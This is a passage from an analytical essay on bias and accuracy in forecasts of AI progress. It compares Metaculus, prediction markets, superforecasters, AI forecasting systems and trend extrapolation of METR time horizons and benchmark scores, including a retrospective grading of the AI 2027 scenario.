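The 2021 study also checked for bias, using each question's forecast a quarter of the way through the question's life, before the answer became obvious. The community's probabilities implied that about 17 of the 41 developments would happen, but only 11 did, which suggests the community expected too much progress. If the questions had been independent, a calibrated community would have seen 11 or fewer about 2.5% of the time. But a slow year for AI could have affected many questions at once, and every question had a deadline less than a year away.

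Some of these misses had little to do with AI's abilities. On one question, apparently nobody had tried to improve the score. On another, a system met the technical standard, but its developers hadn't submitted the work to a journal as the question required. Users who gave such events too high a probability may have judged the technology correctly.

The community's forecasts on the study's 16 numeric questions showed no bias, with eight results above the forecast and eight below. But the forecasts were overconfident. Only two results fell in the middle half of the community's distribution, where a calibrated forecast would put about eight.

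The AI Progress Tournament was a better test because it was larger and offered prizes. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned its 111 questions from Metaculus in 2019, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) calculated the percentile of the final forecast where each result fell. If forecasts are unbiased and calibrated, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. Across all 69 questions, they were close enough to even that Prieto found no evidence of bias. Separating the questions by subject gave a different result.

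| Subject | Example | Progress compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a test of language or image recognition | Faster |
| Computing power | Performance per dollar of the best graphics chip | Slower |
| Research output | Number of new papers in a branch of machine learning | Slower |
| Economy | Market value of certain technology companies | Slightly slower, but within chance |

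Errors in opposite directions had largely cancelled, so a correction learned from the whole tournament would have been close to zero, leaving the benchmark forecasts too low. Applying a correction learned from the benchmarks to everything would have made the computing and research forecasts worse. An analyst therefore has to correct each subject separately, with fewer past questions to learn from.

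Prieto doubted that some of the other questions measured AI progress. One set concerned the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest don't have graphics chips. Others concerned the number of papers published in six months, which can depend on when conferences set their deadlines. The benchmark result matters most for forecasting capabilities, and Hypermind's forecasters also underestimated progress over the same period.

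The tournament's forecasts weren't very accurate either. Their average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on Metaculus. An even spread over the whole range scores zero, and about 30% of the tournament's forecasts did worse than that. When a forecast was too high, the result was more often below its 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th, whereas calibrated forecasts would have four times as many results between the 10th and 50th as below the 10th. Prieto found no large miss that depended on a paper appearing the day before the deadline.

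Questions attracted between 25 and 100 forecasters, and forecasts on questions with more forecasters were no more accurate. This could mean that the remaining error was common to everyone, but averaging more than a few dozen forecasts also does little to reduce noise. Forecasts for deadlines about two years away were no less accurate than those for deadlines within a year.

No later study seems to have repeated these measurements, so Metaculus' signed error on the AI questions that resolved in 2025 and 2026 is unknown. Most of the tournament's questions came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Metaculus' high place in Steinhardt's ranking also dates from 2023. Someone who chose Metaculus today for its low bias on AI would be relying on a record more than three years old.

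### Why a market price can stay biased

Traders will correct a mistaken price only if the profit is worth the effort, the risk and the wait.

The wait matters for AI because many questions have distant deadlines. Suppose a contract pays a dollar in T years if a milestone happens, its true probability is q, and a trader can earn a yearly return of r elsewhere. The trader gains by buying "Yes" only if

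price < q / (1 + r)^T

and by buying "No" only if

price > 1 − (1 − q) / (1 + r)^T.

Between these two prices, even a trader who knows the true probability would expect to earn more by investing elsewhere. The ranges below assume that other investments return 5% a year.

| True probability | Price range with one year left | Price range with five years left |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10–14 cents | 8–29 cents |
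| 60% | 57–62 cents | 47–69 cents |
| 90% | 86–90 cents | 71–92 cents |

With five years left, the price of a milestone with a 10% chance can be up to 19 points too high but only 2 points too low before traders gain by tying up money to correct it. For a milestone with a 90% chance, the price can be up to 19 points too low but only 2 points too high. Errors towards 50% therefore tend to persist. This could hide underestimation of milestones that traders consider unlikely and add to underestimation of those that are nearly certain. The ranges narrow if the market pays interest on traders' money and widen if it charges fees.

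Fees can't have mattered much on Polymarket, a large cryptocurrency-based market. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a page of Polymarket trading data, lists no fees on about $1 million of trading.

A lack of traders is a bigger problem. The following year's version of that contract had attracted 99 traders and about $6,000 of trading when Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* recorded it. Only $1,596 was available to trade against, and a "Yes" share cost 82 cents. Even someone certain of a gold medal who could have spent that full amount at that price would have made only about $350, and few experts would study a question carefully for that much. By comparison, traders bet more than $170 million on a ceasefire between the United States and Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026).

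Even that much money didn't prevent arguments about how to settle the contracts. Traders are forecasting what the contract's judge will decide, which can differ from what happened. Polymarket's 2025 Olympiad contract was about whether "any AI" would win a gold medal, but "Yes" would pay out only if the results of one of two outside competitions, the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize, showed that an AI had won. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved the same gold-medal score. Yet in the last trades that Struct lists, "Yes" cost 0.1 cents. Traders evidently expected it to pay nothing, probably because the labs had not entered either competition. The Grand Challenge also required models to be open source, and the labs' models weren't.

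### Prices before the Olympiad gold medal

More market prices survive for AI performance at the International Math Olympiad than for any other AI capability question. Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, had at least two large markets on it. The first, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, covered only the July 2025 contest. Saved copies of the page are undated, but they can be ordered by the number of people who had traded in the market, which can only grow.

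The second, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, grew out of Christiano's bet with Yudkowsky and attracted about 2,900 traders. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, ran a real-money market, *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, which had $88,019 of trading.

| Market | Point before the contest | Price of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, 2025 contest | 142 traders | 69% |
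| Manifold, 2025 contest | 206 traders | 51% |
| Manifold, 2025 contest | 294 traders | 44% |
| Manifold, 2025 contest | 318 traders | 38% |
| Manifold, any contest by the end of 2025 | Earlier copy | 79% |
| Manifold, any contest by the end of 2025 | Later copy | 45% |
| Kalshi, before 2026 | Around April 2025 | 30 cents |

As the contest approached, traders on both Manifold markets became less confident that AI would win gold, but it did. The last recorded prices had signed errors of +62 and +55 points. On the first market, an early price was a much better forecast than a late one. In 2024, commenters on the second market reported price jumps of 20 and 30 points around the news that Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard.

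These errors are weak evidence of bias. An event with a 38% chance happens more than a third of the time, and all the prices concern the same event. The medal also depended on luck. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems that the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Five correct answers were just enough for gold. If one more problem had been very hard, both models might have missed gold, and the drop in prices would have looked correct.

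Kalshi's price is harder to interpret because the exchange relied on the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the AIMO Prize, to settle the contract. Compared with what AI could do, the price of 30 cents was 70 points too low. If Kalshi settled the contract as "No", it was 30 points too high as a forecast of the payout. An analyst measuring a market's bias must therefore decide whether to compare the price with AI's actual capability or with the payout, and the choice can reverse the sign of the error.

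The larger Manifold market was also ambiguous. It would resolve "Yes" if either Christiano or Yudkowsky conceded that an AI had succeeded, so traders had to predict the two men's judgment as well as the technology. Christiano explained in the comments that he meant an AI that was built before the contest and worked within the contest's time limits, with no credit for partial solutions. He would have given a 10% chance instead of 8% if an AI could have attempted the 2025 problems until the end of the year.

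Small changes in wording also make it hard to compare markets with platforms. Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* had a median of November 2025 from only 15 forecasters. AI labs won gold four months before that date, but with experimental models the public couldn't use, so their success didn't settle the question.

There seems to be no published price history for a market on AI solving a Millennium Prize problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution on 8 September. In the summer before the solution, top human and AI forecasters had given only a 5% chance of such a success within the year, according to the blogger Scott Alexander (Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). Todd expects that formal validation could take several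 years, so a market that paid out only once the prize was awarded could have tied up traders' money long after the capability existed.

Nobody appears to have measured the average signed error of prediction markets over a large set of AI capability questions. The Olympiad prices show that traders can give an outcome a low probability shortly before it happens, but they don't show whether markets are more or less biased than experts. The experts' 8.6% forecast in the 2022 tournament can't be fairly compared with prices from 2025 because it came almost three years earlier, before ChatGPT's release.

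### AI systems that forecast

AI systems have recently become another possible source of forecasts. A typical system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for relevant news and prompts several language models for a probability. The system built by the company Cassi AI then uses another model to examine their reasoning and produce the final forecast.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI forecasting systems with superforecasters. It generates some questions automatically from data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict, and takes the rest from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's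 system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. Three months earlier, the superforecasters had led the nearest AI on those questions by 80.3 points to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters and sells their forecasts, objects to the comparison. The superforecasters gave their answers in July 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems that answered different questions two years later. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their usual method. Good Judgment also considers many of the questions too easy to answer from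 databases. For example, one market question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

The most important objection for anyone choosing a source is that the AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench showed forecasters the current market price for market questions, and the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 scored worse than the price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it, according to *The copier line*. A system that repeats the market price will also repeat the market's bias, and it would add almost no new information to a pool that already contains the market.

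Metaculus' FutureEval tournaments avoid some of these problems. Ten of the site's professional forecasters (Pros) answer the same questions as the AI systems during the same period, and Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the systems. It then scores the combined forecast of the ten best AI systems against that of the Pros, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Tournament | AI team's score against the Pros |
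|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two differences are too small to distinguish from chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten Pros still beat every individual AI system, down from nine in the spring. Good Judgment's remaining objection, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, is that Metaculus' Pros are not its own superforecasters, who work in teams. FutureEval's questions resolve within months, so the results provide little evidence about longer-range forecasts.

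AI systems have also done well in open competition with people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026, while the tournament was still running. De Neufville has worked with one of the companies that build these systems.

FutureEval's results also test selection within one kind of source. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the −0.26 of the best ten. In spring, the top-ranked system alone had scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. Metaculus chose the spring teams using questions that the Pros hadn't answered, so the systems' luck on the test questions didn't influence the choice. As with Mannes and colleagues' economists, a small group of good forecasters beat both the single best one and the whole crowd. But the scores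 measure overall accuracy, so they don't show that selection removed any bias.

### Are AI systems biased about AI?

The spring tournament's 297 questions covered 17 subjects, including AI, but Metaculus published no separate results for the AI questions. ForecastBench reports scores by question type and also gives no separate figure for AI capabilities. No one else seems to have published an average signed error for AI systems on questions about AI.

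Alexander believes the best AI forecasters share the human bias. As evidence, he cites their 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize problem and says top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. But the 5% is a single forecast, and he acknowledges that some experts don't think there is a problem.

Metaculus's own AI systems may underestimate AI progress. Their standard instructions include the advice that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible for elections and wars, but it would tend to lower forecasts of whether AI will reach a new milestone by December, much as superforecasters' habits may have done in 2022. Developers could remove the instruction for AI questions, but they would need to test whether that reduced the bias or replaced it with overestimation.

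Testing an AI system on hundreds of questions would cost far less than putting them to a panel of experts, but the extra questions might not improve the estimate of its bias much. In the earlier example with correlated errors, going from five past questions to 100 would reduce the variance of the estimated bias only from 86.4 to 72.7, because one surge in AI progress would affect most of the questions. Testing over several years would help more, but developers change their systems every few months, and a bias measured in one version may not carry over to the next.

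## Mechanical trend extrapolation

A rule for continuing a trend stays the same until someone rewrites it, unlike AI forecasting systems, which developers keep changing. An analyst can also apply the rule to data from two years ago and see immediately how far it would have missed, whereas nobody can ask a panel today what it would have predicted then. This should make a trend line's bias easier to measure than any other source's. However, the analyst has to make several choices to define the rule, and on AI questions those choices can change the forecast several-fold.

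### From past results to a forecast

The analyst first chooses a measure with a long enough history to show a trend and enough room for further improvement. Few benchmarks have both, because models soon master them. Epoch AI therefore combined nearly 40 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models released years apart on one scale.

The next choice is a transformation, which should make steady progress look like a straight line. If a quantity grows by a constant proportion, as time horizons roughly do, its logarithm rises in a straight line. A percentage score can't grow that way for long because it can't pass 100%. The usual transformation for such scores is the log-odds,

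log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the score as a fraction. On this scale, going from 50% to 73% is as big a step as going from 73% to 88%. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 10% to 20% in a year. The three rules then give very different forecasts:

| Years after the 20% score | Straight line | Constant growth | Straight line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% | 36% |
| 2 | 40% | 80% | 56% |
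| 3 | 50% | 160% (impossible) | 74% |
| 4 | 60% | 320% (impossible) | 87% |

The analyst must also decide how far back the data should go. Fitting the trend to a long period averages out lucky and unlucky results from individual models, but a change of pace takes longer to show up. A change shows up sooner with a short period, though the analyst may mistake two or three lucky results for a new trend.

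Finally, the forecast needs an error band. The simplest way to set one is to use the statistical uncertainty in the slope, but that assumes the trend won't change. A safer way is to repeat the extrapolation from many past dates and make the band as wide as the errors those forecasts would have had.

People who follow the same data closely still choose different doubling times. In April 2026, two members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, shortened their estimates of how long time horizons take to double (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Daniel Kokotajlo went from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. Over a year, a horizon grows 4.5-fold at the old rate, 6.3-fold at Lifland's new rate and 8-fold at Kokotajlo's.

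### The tournament's two algorithms

Individual participants in the 2022 tournament did not beat either of the Forecasting Research Institute's two simple algorithms, "no change" and "continue the current trend", on the 38 questions with known outcomes. There is weak evidence that the participants' pooled median beat "no change", but it didn't beat the trend algorithm.

The algorithms did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The institute's summary doesn't give the algorithms' scores on the AI questions alone, but we can estimate what such rules would have forecast for some of them.

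A forecast of no change can't overestimate the best score on a benchmark, because a record can't fall. The record on MATH was 50.3% at the end of June 2022. The 2024 result was apparently between 80% and 95%, so a forecast of no change would have been too low by about 30 points or more. The experts' median forecast of 80% was much closer.

The trend rule's forecast for MATH depends almost entirely on whether the data include Minerva, which ended nearly 18 months of scores near 7%. An analyst who extended the trend the day before Minerva's release would have forecast about 7% for the end of 2024. A day later, a straight line through the first and latest scores would have passed 100% in early 2024, and a line in log-odds would have reached 99% by the end of that year. The rule's forecast could therefore have been more than 70 points too low or somewhat too high.

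Neither rule is much use for the Olympiad question. The "no change" rule gives a gold medal zero probability, for which the log score's penalty is infinite if the medal is won. The trend rule had no series of past medals to extend. To forecast a milestone like this, the analyst must find a related measure that has a trend and then judge what level of it would be enough for gold.

The two algorithms' overall record is therefore a poor reason to trust either one on AI. "No change" is close to the worst possible rule for a field where the best results keep improving, and the trend rule requires a measure that changes more smoothly than MATH scores did.

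### How METR's time horizon works

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt at such a measure. The organisation pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. Then it has an AI model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes this as a logistic curve, which can be written as

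chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β),

where t is the task's length, H is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours has an 80% horizon of 2 hours.

The curve describes an average over many tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

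To find the trend, METR plots the logarithm of H against the release dates of leading models and fits a straight line. Extending the line gives

future horizon = current horizon × 2^(months ahead / doubling time).

METR found that this exponential fit the models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing and small differences in the data could therefore have greatly changed the estimated ceiling.

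### Testing the trend from March 2025

In March 2025 the longest 50% horizon was about 1 hour. METR found that it had doubled about every 7 months over the long run, but some recent data suggested a doubling time of 4 months. Todd recalls that it was unclear at the time whether the faster pace would last. The table extends both trends from 1 hour and compares them with horizons METR measured later.

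| Model and date | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling | METR's estimate | METR's error range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.2 hours | 4 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 hours | 6.7 hours | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Longest for a public model, November 2026 report | 7 hours | 32 hours | 27 hours, on new tasks | – |

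The first two estimates come from METR (2026) and the third from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The last comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also reports a doubling time of 3.6 months.

The 7-month forecast was below METR's whole error range for each of the first three models, and by November it was about 20 hours too low. The 4-month forecast was within the range for all three models, though always below the central estimate, and in November it was 5 hours too high.

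The long-run trend would still have missed the actual result even with an error band based on the slope alone. METR's interval for the doubling time over the whole period was 162 to 223 days. Starting from 1 hour, that gives 7 to 14 hours after 20 months.

### What changing the tasks does to the comparison

METR changed its tasks twice during this test. In January 2026 it expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. The retested models' time horizons changed as a result. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of an early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The 4-month forecast for GPT-5 was almost exactly right on the original tasks but a third too low on the revised ones.

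By May 2026 the new set was also running out of difficult tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added tasks that take people far longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Without harder tasks, METR couldn't have measured a horizon of 27 hours reliably. But the March 2025 forecast was about the old tasks, so the comparison uses two different scales.

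The mixture can be badly misleading. An increase from 12 hours in February 2026 to 27 hours in November implies a doubling time of almost 8 months, more than twice the 3.6 months that METR reported. The new tasks may be harder for AI than old ones of the same length, or the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 may have been too high. The best model in the November report may also have come out some months before the report.

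If the 3.6-month trend held throughout and the new tasks account for the whole discrepancy, the best model of March 2025 would have had a horizon of about 34 minutes on the new scale. Doubling every 4 months from there gives 18 hours by November 2026, which is 9 hours too low instead of 5 hours too high. The 4-month forecast could therefore be too high or too low, but the 7-month forecast is too low on either scale.

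Other doubts about the measurements don't make the 7-month forecast accurate either. METR normally ignores failed human attempts and treats its estimates of task length as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for the uncertainty in those lengths and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but dividing 27 hours by 2.3 still leaves almost 12. One possible bias remains untested. If METR's stronger professionals tended to do the harder tasks, the estimated lengths of those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

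A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30, but difficulty rose steadily beyond that. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed this easier range between GPT-4 and early 2025, so horizons in that period may have grown faster than ability did. If so, the acceleration since then is even greater than the doubling times suggest.

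### Choosing the window in January 2026

An analyst starting again in January 2026 had more data but no obvious trend to extend. METR's post that month gave doubling times for three windows. The last column extends each trend for a year from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Forecast for November 2026 |
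|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 93 hours |

The longest window's forecast was 8 hours below the reported 27 hours, while the shortest window's forecast of 93 hours was 66 hours too high. Even if the new tasks had halved every horizon, 93 hours would still have been far too high. Someone who switched to the shortest window because long windows had underestimated AI in 2025 would have overshot badly.

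Short windows are unreliable partly because they contain few models. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Five months later, using the same original tasks, METR estimated 109 days for the whole period since the start of 2024, shorter than either of Greenblatt's estimates.

Cotra's forecasts show how tempting it is to overreact. On 14 January 2026 she noted that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she forecast 24 hours because the recent pace might be faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In March she wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. With about a month left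 in the year, the highest reported horizon was 27 hours. Unless the new tasks miss a great deal of progress, her January forecast was good and her March revision made it worse.

She based her view on more than a single number. METR's set contained 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. But the error range for that model, 5.3 to 66 hours, was consistent with both forecasts.

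### When the trend is right but the milestone isn't

Most people who extrapolate time horizons want to know when AI will be able to do some real job, so they need to know what horizon the job requires. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary for fully automating a company's programming from 3 years to 1 year. With a 4-month doubling time, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about 6 months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that perhaps no finite horizon is enough.

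They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, so that no help counts as zero, and then project that number to keep doubling. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the next two doublings make them 2 and then 3 times as fast. This measure is closer to the milestone, but someone has to estimate the speed-up, and surveys of programmers are much less objective than test results.

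Time horizons on real work are much shorter than METR's. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from ECI scores with the horizons that OpenAI and Google published for tasks their staff gave to AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend.

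Critics replied that ECI may not be the best basis for Naam's comparison and that some tasks inside a company may be impossible for anyone. METR also deliberately uses self-contained tasks whose success a computer can check, and it says that AI does worse on messier work. In November, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. So even an accurate forecast of METR's measure could overestimate what AI will do in an office.

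### Tests on benchmarks and capability indices

AI progress also sped up on measures other than time horizons. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. An analyst who extended the old trend from April 2024 to November 2025 would have predicted a gain of about 13 points instead of 24. At the old pace, a 24-point gain would have taken another 17 months. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons, beginning in October 2024.

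A forecast from a fixed trend gets less accurate the further ahead it goes. If horizons double every 4 months but the analyst assumes they double every 7, the forecast is 2.4 times too low after one year and 5.9 times too low after two. Refitting the line each year helps, but if the fitting window is long, it still contains mostly old data.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether other curves would have done better. The analysts compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date. They fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on later results, then added one more result to the early data and repeated the process. Their main comparison used forecasts up to six months ahead. They used four measures of AI capability, which were ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics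 benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

On every measure except WeirdML, a single straight line did worse than curves that allowed acceleration. The best of these curves used one line for ordinary language models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. On WeirdML, the single straight line did best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that AI companies haven't trained for, but it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

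Forecasters couldn't have used the winning curve in early 2024, because there were no reasoning models to fit its second line to. Epoch AI chose the candidate curves in 2026, when it already knew about the change. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the test shows that progress sped up but doesn't show how fast it will be next. The measures that sped up are also mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can train models on the results.

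FrontierMath is a harsher test because its best score rose from about 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Suppose an analyst had drawn a line from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025 and extended it by nine months. The line would have started at either 2% or 24%, depending on whether the analyst used the best score from just before or just after OpenAI announced o3.

| Rule | Starting from 2% | Starting from 24% |
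|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 70% | 53% |
| Straight line in log-odds | 91% | 55% |

All four forecasts were too low, by 3 to 41 points. The log-odds rule was nearly right when its window included the jump that o3 caused, but missed by 39 points when the window began a few weeks later. Nothing at the time showed which starting point to prefer, so the successful version alone would give the misleading impression that extrapolation had predicted FrontierMath.

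### Near the ceiling

On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, extrapolation gave forecasts that were too high. At the end of 2024, o3 raised the best score from 55% to 71.7%. Gaining the same number of percentage points in 2025 would have brought it to 88%, which was also the median forecast in AI Digest's survey. The same gain in log-odds would have brought it to 84%. The actual result was 80.9%.

Even log-odds can overshoot, because they assume that a perfect score is possible. Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of the benchmark's problems are faulty, and all the models it has tested have together solved only 87%, though it doubts that faulty problems explain the whole shortfall. An analyst can allow for a lower maximum by replacing 1 − p with c − p in the formula, where c is the highest achievable score. With c at 90%, the same step gives 82%. The close match is partly luck, since the gain in 2025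 did not have to equal the one before it.

A benchmark's maximum score is easy to overlook when scores aren't percentages. Averaging the limits of the seven RE-Bench tasks gives a maximum of about 1.82, but some respondents to the survey forecast higher scores.

Correcting a trend rule for its past misses raises the same problem as correcting probabilities. The analyst has to make the correction on a scale without limits, such as log-odds, and even then the corrected forecast can exceed a real ceiling of, say, 90%.

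### AI 2027 as an accelerating trend

An analyst who expects progress to keep speeding up can build that into the rule. Suppose a horizon starts at 1 hour and takes 4 months to double, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. After 20 months the horizon is about 95 hours, compared with 32 if the doubling time stays fixed. After 40 months it is infinite, because the doubling times add up to 4/0.1 = 40 months. Small assumptions about acceleration can therefore change a long-range forecast greatly, and data from a short period can barely distinguish them.

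*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a prominent forecast of this kind. In its scenario, AI speeds up AI research, making progress in AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In 2027, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, assessed its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They expressed each result as a pace, where 0.5 means progress was half as fast as in the scenario. Their overall figure in February 2026 was about 0.65.

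| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Trend from the authors' April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

The overall grade depends on how the authors combined the results. The mean of all 15 predictions is 0.75, and the median is 0.84. The authors preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. The time-horizon grade would be only 0.66 if measured against the faster trend in a graph that the authors originally published, which contained an error.

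The scenario was therefore too aggressive overall, though nearly right on time horizons and slightly too cautious on revenue. Progress being slower than it predicted isn't clear evidence of bias. Todd notes that the scenario showed what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, and their median dates were later.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also used the grade to correct the forecast after the fact. In the scenario, programming is automated about 21 months after the publication date. At 0.65 of the predicted pace, that would take 32 months, which moves the event from the beginning of 2027 to the end. By July they had more data and raised the pace to about 0.75, which shortens the time to 28 months and moves the date to August 2027. The 70–90% range Todd cites is the AI Futures Project's estimate from August.

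In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution to the speed of research was then five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

That estimate is much less secure than a benchmark score. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that one published figure, a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025, comes from Anthropic's own capability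 index, and that METR had no decisive evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

The speed-up of research is also only one part of the scenario, so being five months ahead on it doesn't contradict an overall pace below 1. But if the estimate is right, slowing the whole *AI 2027* timeline by the factor learned in February would have made its forecast of AI's effect on research less accurate just nine months later.

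## Both remedies tested on past forecasts

Lifland and Kokotajlo had to revise their correction to *AI 2027* within months. To see whether other corrections last longer, we can apply each remedy to earlier rounds of forecasts, using only the results available at the time, and test it on the next round. The corrected and reweighted figures below are new calculations from published forecasts and results.

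### Choosing a source in 2022, 2024 and 2025

In July 2022, a careful user had little evidence for choosing among sources of AI forecasts. Hypermind's crowd had recently missed the MATH result by 37.6 points. Metaculus users had shown no bias on the 16 numeric AI questions in the 2021 study, although their ranges were too narrow. AI experts had no scored forecasts, and Steinhardt suspected that most of them would have done worse than Hypermind. Superforecasters had an excellent record, but it was on geopolitics rather than AI.

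Someone who required a track record in forecasting AI would have picked Metaculus, which did well on both of the 2023 benchmarks. Choosing by general forecasting skill would have led them to the superforecasters, who did worse than the experts on all four of the tournament's AI questions.

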